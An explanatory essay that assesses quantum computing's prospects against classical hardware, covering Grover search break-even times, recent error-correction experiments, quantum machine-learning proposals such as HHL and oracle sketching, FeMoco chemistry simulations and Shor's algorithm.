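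They also analyzed a real algorithm, simulated annealing, which looks for the best combination of many choices by making random changes and mostly keeping the improvements. For a problem with 512 two-way choices, a quantum step takes 440 milliseconds and an ordinary one takes 7 nanoseconds. The table gives the break-even times. Only the quadratic row describes the actual algorithm, and the others show what the break-even times would be for larger speedups with the same step times.

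| Speedup | Against 1 core | Against 1,000 cores | Against a million cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Hoefler and colleagues compared a hypothetical quantum computer with one custom chip that has as many transistors as Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. The quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits and can operate on all of them at once every 10 microseconds. They calculated how complicated each check of a candidate could be if the quantum computer had to outperform the chip within 10⁶ seconds, or about two weeks. With a quadratic speedup, each check could use only 68 simple logic operations, a fifth of what one 16-bit multiplication needs. Hardly any useful check is that simple. A quartic speedup would allow 2.8 million multiplications per check.

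They argue that their conclusion would hold even if quantum hardware improved by several orders of magnitude. That seems a little too strong. By their own formula, a quantum computer 100 times faster could use up to 680,000 logic operations per check, which is enough for some real problems. That limit assumes it is competing with only one chip, though, and against 1,000 chips it would fall to 680.

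Newer work has reduced the resources needed for error correction. In 2024, Craig Gidney, Noah Shutty and Cody Jones proposed a way to prepare magic states using about the same resources as a simple logical gate. If all of that saving went into speed, it would roughly match a case Babbush and colleagues had already calculated, in which Toffoli gates are 100 times faster. In that case, quantum annealing would overtake 1,000 cores after 32 days, but overtaking a million would still take 88 years.

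Better error-correcting codes mainly save qubits. *Mitten Codes* (Ivezic, 2026) reports on a design from Caltech and the company Oratomic that fits 195 logical qubits into 975 data qubits, so far only in simulation. *Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Good qLDPC Codes* (Zhang, Zhu and Li, 2025) proposes a scheme for related codes in which the number of physical qubits per logical qubit stays constant as the computer grows. Even with the best of these codes, the extra time rises slightly faster than the code distance. Such codes could let an operator afford more quantum computers, but Grover search benefits more from a faster computer than from additional ones.

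Bitcoin mining is close to an ideal case for Grover's algorithm, because miners search for a number that passes a fixed test and have no better method than trying candidates. Even so, *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) concludes that ordinary mining hardware remains faster and cheaper.

The most encouraging recent estimate comes from a better algorithm, a new type of quantum walk. Quantum walks are the quantum counterpart of programs that explore possibilities through random steps. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) estimates that the new type would reach break-even in less than a day, about a million times sooner than earlier walks on the same hardware. The estimate optimistically assumes physical operations that take 20 nanoseconds, but it still supports the advice of Babbush and colleagues to look for speedups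 beyond quadratic ones.

### Does error correction cost ten orders of magnitude?

Moreno estimates on the EA Forum that error correction and other hardware demands reduce speed by about ten orders of magnitude. That is about right for a computer's total output but too high for the delay of a single operation. A Toffoli gate of 170 microseconds is about 500,000 times slower than one cycle of a 3-gigahertz processor, or between five and six orders of magnitude. Error correction accounts for only part of that gap, since the Toffoli gate is about 8,500 times slower than a physical quantum operation of 20 nanoseconds.

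The rest of the gap comes from the number of operations each machine can do at once. Hoefler and colleagues' custom chip has room for 387,000 16-bit arithmetic units, while their quantum computer has room for 21 multipliers. The A100 performs 195 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the quantum computer performs 10,500, a ratio of almost 20 billion. Babbush and colleagues also estimated a gap of ten orders of magnitude, but they multiplied the time an operation takes by the amount of hardware it occupies.

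For a search that can be split across ordinary computers, total output is the right measure, so Moreno's conclusion about generic problems holds. The smaller gap applies when each step depends on the result of the previous one, and quadratic speedups look less hopeless in that case.

An exponential speedup can make up for a quantum computer's disadvantage of ten orders of magnitude. If the computing time on an ordinary computer doubles with every particle added to a simulation, adding 33 particles multiplies it by 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, which is roughly enough to offset that disadvantage. For example, *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that a machine with 6,808 qubits could calculate the lowest energy of FeMoco, a standard test molecule, in 23.6 hours.

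### IBM's 70 logical qubits

Reports of progress often count logical qubits, but researchers use the term loosely. *Scalable logical qubits* (2026) recommends asking how many rounds of error correction an experiment performed and whether the logical qubits made fewer errors than the physical ones.

In December 2026, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) described a widely reported experiment by IBM and the University of Chicago as a calculation on 70 error-corrected logical qubits. The research paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), describes error detection instead. Extra qubits checked for errors during each run, and the researchers threw away every run in which a check found an error, rather than correcting it.

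The task was to run a circuit of random gates and sample its output. This has no practical use but is very hard for ordinary computers. The original circuit had 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates on 70 logical qubits, and used 97 physical qubits. It produced 2,051 accepted samples in about 16 minutes.

In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) checked the result by calculating the probabilities of all the published samples, which took 37 minutes on 256 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Their method, described in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, relied on the qubits forming an open chain. Rojas's later statement that no supercomputer could check the result in a reasonable time was therefore mistaken.

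The IBM team then ran a new circuit with the qubits in a ring, and the three joined the revised paper as coauthors. The new circuit has 64 logical qubits, 2,336 two-qubit operations and 314 T gates, and uses 76 physical qubits. Manabe and colleagues calculate that their method can't practically simulate it, though someone may find a method that can.

Discarding bad runs cut each gate's effective error rate to about a tenth, which is an achievement at this size. But only about one run in 2,600 passed all the checks. If the circuit were twice as large and errors stayed as frequent, about one in seven million would pass. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection alone can't scale indefinitely.

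In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, Hangleiter (2026) argues that sampling experiments have shown that quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones, although he found that less than half of the research community seems to agree. He also says that none of the experiments so far helps with a problem anyone needs to solve.

### Quantinuum's 0.0005%

Quantinuum's result is better evidence of progress towards long calculations, because its researchers corrected errors and kept every run. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used Helios, a computer whose 98 qubits are electrically charged atoms. In each of 29,000 runs, they tried to store one logical qubit through 20 rounds of checks, and they lost it in three. That is an error rate of about 5 in a million per round, though with only three failures, the true rate could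 easily be from 3 to 9 in a million.

The improvement with code size matters more than the record itself:

| Distance | Physical qubits | Errors per round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 5 | 37 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 7 | 73 | 1 in 200,000 |

Each step up in distance made errors about 12 times rarer, so the machine operates far below the threshold. If that trend continued, a distance of 19 would cut the error rate to about 2 in a trillion, using 541 physical qubits per logical qubit. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, whom Rojas quotes, thinks a scaled-up version could become useful with "less than a million physical qubits".

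The 0.0005% applies to a qubit in storage. In a separate test with two logical qubits at distance 5, random Clifford gates failed about 7 times in 100,000, compared with 95 in 100,000 for bare physical qubits. The researchers haven't yet shown T gates on these logical qubits. They also ran the decoders after the experiment had finished. That works for storage and Clifford gates, but T gates require the decoder to keep up with the computer, because the decoder's results determine what the computer does next. Some of the decoders they tested already seem fast enough.

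Quantinuum has also encoded two logical qubits together in 20 data qubits. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of these logical qubits made about a quarter as many errors per Clifford gate as unencoded ones, again without discarding any runs.

Grover's algorithm needs more than Clifford gates, and it has only run on toy problems. *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025) describes a search with two right answers, in which the best classical strategy succeeds 46% of the time. The quantum version succeeded 76% of the time on unencoded qubits. In simulations of the same machine using logical qubits, it succeeded only about 40% of the time, so the encoding introduced more errors than it removed. Encoding has since reduced errors in Clifford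 gates on Helios, but nobody has yet repeated the search at that level of accuracy.

*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that the first practical uses will need between a million and a billion operations, and that chemistry, code-breaking and optimization will need between a billion and a trillion. IBM's circuits had fewer than 3,000 operations.

Machines like Helios are also slow. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a large computer made of trapped atoms would need about 17 milliseconds for a Toffoli gate, 100 times as long as a superconducting computer would. Under the break-even formula, this slowdown multiplies the time to catch up by 10,000, so their most favorable search would need almost three years to overtake a single ordinary core.

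## Can quantum computers make machine learning better?

No known quantum algorithm would make a large language model cheaper to train or run. Researchers have proposed many candidates since 2008, but most lost their advantage once someone included the time needed to move data in and out of the quantum computer, or found a faster method for ordinary computers. The strongest recent result saves memory, not time, and applies to much simpler models.

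### Solving equations with HHL

Many older methods of machine learning come down to linear equations. Fitting a model that adds up weighted features, for example, means finding the list of weights x in

A·x = b

where the data determine the matrix A and the list b. An ordinary computer needs at least N steps to find N unknowns, if only to write them down. In 2008, Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd found a quantum algorithm, now called HHL after their initials, whose running time is roughly proportional to

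log N × s² × κ² / ε

Here s is the number of nonzero entries in each row of A, ε is the acceptable error, and κ is the condition number, which measures how unevenly A stretches lists in different directions. For a trillion unknowns, log₂ N is only about 40.

HHL starts with a quantum state whose amplitudes are the entries of b. It splits this state into components along the directions that A only stretches, works out each stretch factor, and divides each component by its factor. Suppose b has components of 0.6 and 0.8, and A stretches the first direction by 1 and the second by 0.5. Dividing gives the solution, 0.6 and 1.6. The squares of the amplitudes have to add up to 1, so the computer holds 0.35 and 0.94, which are in the same proportion. The condition number is the largest factor divided by the smallest, here 2. When it is large, a tiny error in the smallest factor can ruin the answer.

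This core claim has held up. *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* (Huang, Choi et al., 2026) explains that HHL's speedup follows from the widely believed conjecture that quantum computers can efficiently solve at least one problem that ordinary computers can't. HHL inspired hundreds of algorithms for machine learning and related fields, many with claimed exponential speedups.

### The fine print

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson examined those claims in an essay subtitled "Read the Fine Print" (Aaronson (2015), in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*). HHL keeps its exponential speedup only if the computer can quickly load b and look up the entries of A, and if A has few nonzero entries per row and a small condition number. The user must also accept a summary of x, such as its overlap with another list, because a measurement doesn't reveal the amplitudes.

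Loading is a problem because data are normally stored in ordinary memory, and writing N arbitrary numbers into amplitudes takes about N operations. In theory, many algorithms avoid this step by assuming quantum random-access memory (QRAM), a device that looks up many stored entries in superposition. According to Huang and colleagues, the best known error-corrected designs need resources that grow in proportion to the amount of data. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) add that the ordinary processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often solve the original problem themselves.

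Reading out the answer takes just as much work. Each measurement destroys the state, so recovering d numbers with an overall error of ε takes at least about d/ε² copies. If a quantum computer could train LLaMA-3 70B and hold its 70 billion weights as amplitudes, reading them with an overall error of 1% would require repeating the whole training run about 7 × 10¹⁴ times.

These conditions have been hard to meet in practice. According to *quantum advantage on classical data*, a newsletter from April 2026, Ryan Babbush and other researchers wrote in 2025 that they knew of no paper with a promising real-world use of HHL that offered more than a quadratic speedup. More than 4,000 papers had cited the algorithm by then.

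### How Tang matched a quantum recommender

For a while, product recommendations looked like the best application. A streaming service has a huge, mostly empty table of which customers liked which films, and wants to suggest another film to one of them. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for this whose running time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the table's size. The algorithm avoids the readout problem because it outputs a single good suggestion. In *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*, Aaronson called it arguably the strongest candidate for an exponential quantum speedup on a real-world machine learning problem.

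He wrote this in a post announcing that Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, had matched it with an algorithm for ordinary computers. Tang had examined the loading assumption and found that if a data structure lets a quantum computer prepare a state quickly, a similar one lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely to be picked. A fair comparison should therefore allow both data structures.

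Huang and colleagues use an example to show how an apparent exponential quantum advantage can disappear when an ordinary computer can sample the data at random. The task is to estimate the overlap of two very long lists, x and y, each with squares that add up to 1. The overlap is the sum of the products x_i y_i. A quantum computer can estimate it from two stored states. An ordinary computer can pick entry i with probability x_i², calculate y_i/x_i, and average the results over many picks. With x = (0.6, 0.8) and y = (0.8, 0.6), it gets 1.33 in 36% of picks and 0.75 in the other 64%, so the average approaches 0.96, the exact overlap. Ten thousand picks bring the typical error down to 0.01 or less, however long the lists are.

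Tang later extended the approach to clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most. This left the quantum versions with only a polynomial speedup. The blogger dleykam (2021) pointed out in *a setback for quantum machine learning* that the overhead of error correction makes such speedups unlikely to be useful.

Researchers call this kind of result dequantization. Tang's methods work well on data that a few underlying patterns largely explain, such as tastes in films, but they don't match HHL on large sparse matrices that lack such patterns. *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, therefore predicts a genuine quantum advantage only for inputs with the right structure.

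### Circuits with vanishing gradients

Other researchers have tried to copy the way neural networks learn. A quantum neural network is a circuit with adjustable rotation angles. A developer runs it on some data, measures the output, and adjusts the angles slightly to reduce the error. Such circuits can be short enough to run on today's quantum computers.

In a large circuit, however, the error may hardly respond to any of the angles. A toy example shows how quickly this happens. Rotate each of n qubits by its own angle, measure them all, count each result as +1 or −1, and multiply the results together. The average over many runs is

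cos θ_1 × cos θ_2 × … × cos θ_n

and its slope with respect to the first angle is

−sin θ_1 × cos θ_2 × … × cos θ_n

For random angles, the square of a sine or cosine averages one half, so the square of the slope averages 1/2ⁿ for n qubits. With 50 qubits, a typical slope is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Each run gives only +1 or −1, so the developer would need around 10¹⁵ runs to distinguish that slope from random noise. Those runs would allow one adjustment to one angle.

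Physicists call these flat regions barren plateaus, and they also occur in more realistic circuits with entangled qubits. Training can also get stuck in poor solutions, whose number can grow exponentially. Simpler or more structured circuits avoid barren plateaus, but the same restrictions may make them easy to simulate on an ordinary computer, which would remove the reason to build a quantum one. Researchers still disagree about whether every trainable quantum network is easy to simulate.

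### Building an oracle from a stream of examples

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues, who work at Caltech, Google, MIT and Oratomic, proposed a way around the loading problem that needs neither QRAM nor a trained circuit. They call it quantum oracle sketching. An oracle is a circuit that answers questions about data in superposition, like the one in Grover's search that flips the sign of the right key's amplitude. The simplest oracle here flips the sign of every item x for which f(x) = 1, where f might record whether a review is positive. An amplitude can also point in directions between plus and minus, and turning it by 180° flips its sign. The computer builds the oracle gradually:

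1. An example arrives, consisting of an item x, chosen at random from N possible items, and its value f(x).
2. If f(x) = 1, the computer turns the amplitude of x by 180° × N/M, where M is the number of examples it plans to use. It leaves every other amplitude alone.
3. It discards the example and takes the next one.
4. After M examples, each item has come up about M/N times, so the turns for every item with f(x) = 1 add up to about 180°.

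With 4 items and 400 examples, each turn is 1.8°, and each item comes up about 100 times, for a total of about 180°. An item that comes up 104 times turns by 187.2°, which is 7.2° too far. For N items and M examples, the overall error is about N/M. Random rotations would usually cause a much larger error, about N²/M, and correcting for it would take so many examples that any advantage would disappear. This method avoids the larger error because each rotation affects only one item, so errors on different items don't compound.

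Most algorithms query their oracle many times, and each query uses up a fresh set of examples. For a total error of ε over Q queries, each query can contribute only ε/Q, which takes about N × Q/ε examples. All the queries together need

M ≈ N × Q² / ε

For a million items and an error of 0.1, one query takes about 10 million examples, and 100 queries take 100 billion, because the number of examples grows with the square of the number of queries. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this scaling.

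The square also determines which problems benefit. For a suitable class of problems, they show that a classical machine with memory S needs M × S to be at least about N × Q_C, where Q_C is the number of queries an ordinary algorithm would make. Given the same number of examples as the quantum computer, and ignoring ε, the classical machine therefore needs memory of at least

S ≈ Q_C / Q²

With a quadratic speedup like Grover's, Q_C is about Q², so the formula guarantees no saving. But for some problems, Q stays constant while Q_C grows almost as fast as N, and the saving is exponential.

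### The theorem for classification

Zhao and colleagues connect those problems to linear equations, PCA and classification. In the classification task, each of N items has D features and one of two labels. A linear classifier gives every feature a weight and predicts the label from the sign of the weighted sum. They prove that a quantum computer of size poly(log D) (some fixed power of log D) can predict labels after seeing about N examples, while no classical machine of size D^0.99 can. The same holds for any other exponent below 1. For a million features, log₂ D is about 20 and D^0.99 is about 870,000, but the theorem describes only how the sizes grow and omits constant factors.

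The data have to meet conditions like Aaronson's. Each item must have few nonzero features, the equations must be well conditioned, and the item to classify can't lie too close to the boundary between the labels. The result doesn't rest on any unproven conjecture, and it holds even if the classical machine has unlimited time. If the data keep changing while the rule behind them stays the same, a classical machine with too little memory needs vastly more examples as well.

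The proof that classical machines fail uses specially constructed datasets. It shows that no classical method works on every dataset, but a real collection of reviews may be much easier for classical machines to handle.

### Film reviews and blood cells

To find out how large the saving might be on real data, Zhao and colleagues compared several methods on film reviews from the website IMDb and on gene activity in about 68,000 single blood cells. No ordinary computer could simulate the deep circuits on nearly 60 logical qubits, so they didn't try. Their algorithm provably converges on the exact solution, so they calculated that solution directly and counted the qubits the algorithm would need. For classification, the count is

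2 × log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 4

with each logarithm rounded up, and with s now the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column. For 50,000 reviews with 100,000 features and s = 1,000, that comes to 36 + 10 + 4 = 50 qubits. Doubling both the reviews and the features would add only two.

On both datasets, fewer than 60 logical qubits were enough. Counting one logical qubit as one stored number, Zhao and colleagues report that this is about 10,000 times less memory than classical streaming methods, which update a list of weights as examples arrive, and about a million times less than methods that store the whole dataset. In a more detailed comparison, they say the streaming methods need more than 10,000 stored numbers to match the quantum result. That minimum is only about 170 times the number of qubits, so the full factor of 10,000 probably depends on how closely the accuracies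 have to match.

At this scale, the saving is also worth very little money. Ten thousand numbers take up about 40 kilobytes. Even if 60 logical qubits replaced 60 million numbers, a millionfold saving, those numbers would take up only about 240 megabytes, which fits on a phone. If each logical qubit used 541 physical ones, as in the extrapolation from Quantinuum's experiment, the quantum computer would need more than 32,000 physical qubits. The method would be more valuable where nobody can store the data. *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, Zhao's post on the Quantum Frontiers blog, gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes of data an hour and may keep only one event in 100,000.

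### What the saving costs in time

In the comparison, every method could use as many examples and as much time as it needed. The classical streaming methods came close to their final accuracy within tens of passes over the data. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a simple version of the quantum readout could take around 10⁸ passes if the margin between the labels is about 10⁻⁴. For 50,000 reviews, that would mean processing 5 trillion examples. If each example required just one Toffoli gate lasting 170 microseconds, the quantum computer would need about 27 years to classify one review.

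They expect such worst-case estimates to be too pessimistic, because a prediction can be correct without being precise. Many of the rotations could also run in parallel. But they accept that saving memory this way probably requires extra examples, and that an ordinary computer with enough memory for the data may be faster.

Critics have focused on the gap between the theorem and a useful machine. The newsletter objects that the paper compares its algorithm with general-purpose methods, whereas practitioners tune their methods to each dataset. The paper partly answers this by testing two adaptive methods, which learn which features matter most and allocate memory to those. They improved accuracy by up to 6.9 percentage points at medium memory sizes but by no more than 0.2 at the largest. Methods designed for a single dataset remain untested.

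*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) explains that the qubits must keep their state throughout the data stream and the computer must accept new data during a calculation. Today's machines mostly run jobs prepared in advance, so Markidis tried preparing the whole circuit beforehand, which gives up the proven memory advantage. In simulations with 32 artificial DNA sequences, this method found a related sequence 99% of the time after sampling about half as many fragments as the dataset contains. But even for eight sequences, the circuit had 398,000 two-qubit gates, about 165 times as many as IBM's largest sampling circuit.

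Those gates would also have to be extremely reliable. *On the Optimality and Generalization of Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026), a preprint from QDR Labs, criticizes how the paper counts resources and estimates the tolerable error per gate at roughly ε²/(N × Q²). For 50,000 items (N), 100 queries (Q) and an error of 0.1 (ε), that is about 2 in 100 billion. By comparison, Clifford gates on Quantinuum's logical qubits failed about 7 times in 100,000.

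Zhao's blog post includes the much bolder claim that a quantum computer with 300 logical qubits could beat an ordinary computer that used every atom in the observable universe. The comparison is based on 2³⁰⁰ being about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while estimates of the number of atoms are around 10⁸⁰. Zhao adds that seeing such a contrast would also take datasets and processing time on the scale of the universe.

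Sevilla asked which AI designs quantum computing would favor. Oracle sketching suggests a narrow answer: linear classifiers and PCA, on streams of data too large to store. *Expanding Quantum Oracle Sketching and Classical Shadows* (2026), from QDR Labs, proposes an extension to some nonlinear classifiers, but these are still far simpler than deep networks. Zhao writes that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility for modern generative AI".

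### Training a large model

The most direct proposal for large models came three years earlier, in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (2023). Its training time would grow with the number of training steps, but only with a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. Each adjustment in training depends on products of weights, so the equations aren't linear. The proposal makes them linear by treating these products as extra unknowns, then solves for every training step at once with an algorithm related to HHL. For 70 billion weights, products of up to three weights and 100 steps, there would be about 3 × 10³⁴ unknowns, which the amplitudes of 115 qubits could represent.

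The method requires a sparse network, small adjustments, and training in which errors shrink rather than grow. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute in Munich estimated how long it would take if all these conditions held (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026, *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*). The table shows the point at which the quantum computer would become faster than an ordinary one if it had to return only 100 nonzero weights.

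| Costs included | Weights at break-even | Running time at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | 1,000 | 10⁹ seconds (32 years) |
| Also loading and readout | 1 million | 10¹⁹ seconds (about 300 billion years) |
| The full training process | 10²¹ | more than 10²⁰ seconds (over 3 trillion years) |

In the first two rows, the ordinary computer solves the same enormous set of equations as the quantum computer, which nobody would do in practice. Only the last row compares the quantum method with normal training, and its break-even model is more than 10 billion times larger than LLaMA-3 70B. In the last two rows, the quantum computer would never catch up if the trained network kept even a tenth of its weights.

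Several assumptions favor the quantum computer. Wolf and colleagues assume that each T gate takes only 10 nanoseconds, and they compare the quantum computer with an ordinary processor that does a billion operations a second, while an A100 GPU does 195 trillion. However, they put the quantum computer at a disadvantage by using an older equation solver, the only one with a detailed estimate of the computation required. A newer solver might need several hundred thousand times less computation, but replacing the slow processor with one A100 would roughly cancel that gain in the last row.

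A better quantum computer wouldn't remove the main obstacle, which is the work an ordinary computer has to do to set up the equations. It has to work out how the error depends on every weight, which normal training does at each step. The quantum method does this once every 100 steps, so it can't reduce the total work by more than a factor of 100, however large the model is.

### Running a large model

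Quantum computers are even less suited to generating text, because a language model uses each of its billions of weights only once or twice per token. At the data rate Hoefler and colleagues assumed, just loading the weights would take far too long. Storing the model in qubits isn't realistic either. *On the Computational Complexity of Blind Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) calls directly simulating large quantum language models infeasible at present because it would require too many qubits. A quantum computer might still help AI indirectly, for example by simulating molecules to produce training data.

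Quantum circuits have nevertheless run inside a large language model. In *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (2026) removed eight consecutive blocks from Qwen3-30B, an open model with 48 blocks and 30 billion weights. They replaced them with 32 eight-qubit circuits joined by ordinary calculations. The removed blocks held 16% of the model's weights, while the replacement had only 145,281 adjustable numbers, and the model predicted text almost as well as before. They then ran the trained circuits on a 156-qubit IBM processor while the model generated two passages of 15 tokens. GPUs did the remaining computation.

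The quantum part doesn't explain this success. An ordinary network with the same number of adjustable values did a few percent better in all but one comparison. The module also improved when the team froze the circuits at random angles or removed the gates that entangle the qubits, although they tried each change only once or twice. Transformers can often lose whole blocks with little harm, so a small replacement of almost any kind may be enough. Amoussou and colleagues claim no quantum advantage. They kept the circuits small, partly to avoid barren plateaus. Eight qubits have only 256 amplitudes, so the team could train every circuit by simulating it exactly on ordinary hardware.

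## What could an advanced AI do with a quantum computer?

Moreno told Mazeika that a superintelligence with a quantum computer would be "very capable of chemistry". He meant it could calculate how electrons behave, which determines how molecules react and what properties materials have. Quantum computers would also be very good at breaking certain codes, including many that protect the internet.

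### Which chemistry needs a quantum computer

Exact simulations of electrons overwhelm ordinary computers because electrons repel one another, so the behavior of each depends on all the others. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) calls these simulations especially compelling because chemistry and materials science both depend on the behavior of electrons. But most molecules can be simulated without an exact description, because each electron mainly responds to the average effect of the others, and ordinary computers handle that approximation well. The approximation becomes unreliable in some materials and in clusters of metal atoms with many unpaired electrons, which are common in catalysts.

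Small errors matter because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error in the energy a reaction needs to get going makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of

e^(error / 0.593)

with the error in kilocalories per mole. An error of 1 changes the rate about fivefold, and an error of 5 changes it more than 4,000-fold. Chemists therefore aim for an error of no more than about 1, which they call chemical accuracy.

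AlphaFold shows how much AI can do without a quantum computer. Its developers trained it on protein structures that biologists had already measured. Moreno's explanation was that proteins are "quite classical", so predicting their shape doesn't require tracking the quantum state of their electrons. A quantum version of AlphaFold would therefore have no obvious advantage at that task. But knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to explain how it speeds up a chemical reaction, in which electrons move and bonds break.

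The enzyme nitrogenase turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia at FeMoco, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulfur atoms and one carbon atom. AlphaFold can predict the shape of the protein around the cluster, but it doesn't calculate the energies of the cluster's electrons. Chemists usually estimate such energies with density functional theory, an approximate method, but for FeMoco the results depend heavily on which version they use.

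### FeMoco as a test for quantum computers

The usual test for a future quantum computer is to calculate FeMoco's lowest energy to chemical accuracy, using a simplified model with 113 electrons and 76 orbitals, the regions that electrons can occupy. According to *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025), better algorithms have cut the estimated number of T gates needed for an older, 54-orbital model from about 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10⁸, a factor of about three million.

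In January 2026, Zhai, Li and colleagues reached the target for the larger model without a quantum computer (*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*). They observed that FeMoco has at least 78,750 possible electron arrangements but that each is fairly simple, so the hard part is finding the best one. They ranked the candidates with hundreds of quick calculations, then used more accurate methods on the most promising. Two very different methods gave consistent energies.

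The table compares this with two quantum designs for the 76-orbital model. The surface-code figures come from an estimate by Low and colleagues, cited in *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026). The cat-qubit figures come from *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*. The surface code is the usual choice for error correction on superconducting qubits. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits in which a 0 very rarely flips to a 1 or back, so the computer mainly has to correct errors in the signs of the amplitudes.

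| Method | Machine | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum, surface code | 4.5 million physical qubits | 8.6 hours |
| Quantum, cat qubits | 7,462 physical qubits | 3.3 days |
| Classical, with extrapolation | Frontier supercomputer | Under a minute |
| Classical, without extrapolation | Frontier supercomputer | 22.9 hours |

The fast classical result has no formal error bound. The lowest energy one of the methods reached without extrapolating was 8.76 kilocalories per mole above the final estimate. Even so, FeMoco is no longer evidence that chemists need a quantum computer, and the cat-qubit researchers now use it only as a benchmark for comparing designs. The case for needing a quantum computer is stronger for simulating how quantum materials change over time.

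A single energy is also not enough to design a new catalyst. The model holds the atoms still and leaves out most of the surrounding protein. An AI would need energies for many steps of the reaction and for many candidate molecules. At 8.6 hours per energy, one quantum computer could calculate about 1,000 a year.

### Quantum computers as a source of training data

An AI could get more out of those thousand results by learning from them. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) proposes using quantum computers to produce training data for ordinary models. The quantum computer would simulate molecules that are hard to simulate on classical computers and hard to measure in the laboratory. A neural network on GPUs would learn from the results, then make predictions for millions of similar molecules.

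Reading out a full description of a quantum state would require exponentially many measurements. A technique called classical shadows avoids the need for a full description. The operator prepares the same state many times and measures each qubit in a randomly chosen way. From the stored results, an ordinary computer can estimate many properties of the state, including ones chosen only after the measurements.

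The theory behind the proposal is solid. Researchers have proved that even simple classical models, given training data, can make accurate predictions about some quantum systems that ordinary computers probably can't simulate from scratch. Other problems, such as factoring, probably stay hard however many examples the model is trained on.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI suspect that quantum computers may first have a real effect on AI by producing training data, though they label this as speculation. That depends on finding molecules for which a few thousand quantum results are more useful than the much larger amounts of data ordinary computers can produce, and the FeMoco result suggests there may be fewer such molecules than people thought.

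Mazeika also asked whether a quantum computer would help a superintelligence with forecasting. In general it wouldn't, because faster calculation doesn't supply missing information. The exception is information that arrives in quantum form. If a sensor could pass quantum states to a quantum computer before anyone measured them, the computer could learn some of their properties from exponentially fewer samples than an ordinary computer would need, however powerful. That might help with physics experiments, but not with predicting markets or elections, which don't supply quantum states.

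### Would better chemistry be dangerous?

In *The morality of quantum computing*, Aaronson points out that a quantum computer, unlike a nuclear weapon, won't directly kill anybody. The danger would come from what people or AI systems do with its results. Better predictions of how molecules and materials behave could lead to cheaper fertilizer, better batteries and new drugs, but they could also help someone who wants to cause harm.

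Laboratory work limits both uses. Somebody still has to make a substance, check that it behaves as predicted and produce it in quantity. If calculation takes a tenth of the time needed to develop a new material, instant calculation directly saves at most that tenth. It could save more by preventing failed experiments. A chemist, or an AI running automated laboratories, would save a lot of laboratory time by making 10 candidates instead of 100.

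Sevilla's guess that quantum computers wouldn't add much risk still looks reasonable for engineered organisms. Judging by AlphaFold, ordinary AI can handle much of the relevant biology, so the concern there is mainly AI itself. A quantum computer would matter more for catalysts and unusual materials, but it is harder to see how those could lead to human extinction.

### What Shor's algorithm breaks

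A quantum computer large enough to run the FeMoco calculation would also be roughly large enough to break widely used encryption. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) lists 1,459 logical qubits and about a billion Toffoli gates for one run of the calculation. One run of Shor's algorithm against RSA-2048, a common type of key, takes 1,399 logical qubits and about 700 million Toffoli gates, and an attacker would need about nine runs.

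RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring. Its public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. The repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm uses is easy to see with small numbers. To factor 15, take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 15:

7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, …

The remainders when powers of 7 are divided by 15 repeat every 4 steps. Half of 4 is 2, and 7² = 49. One less is 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and one more is 50, which shares the factor 5. For a 2,048-bit number, the repeating pattern is far too long to write out, but a quantum computer can still find its length. The best classical method needs about 2¹¹² operations, which would take about 160 million years on a machine that does 10¹⁸ a second.

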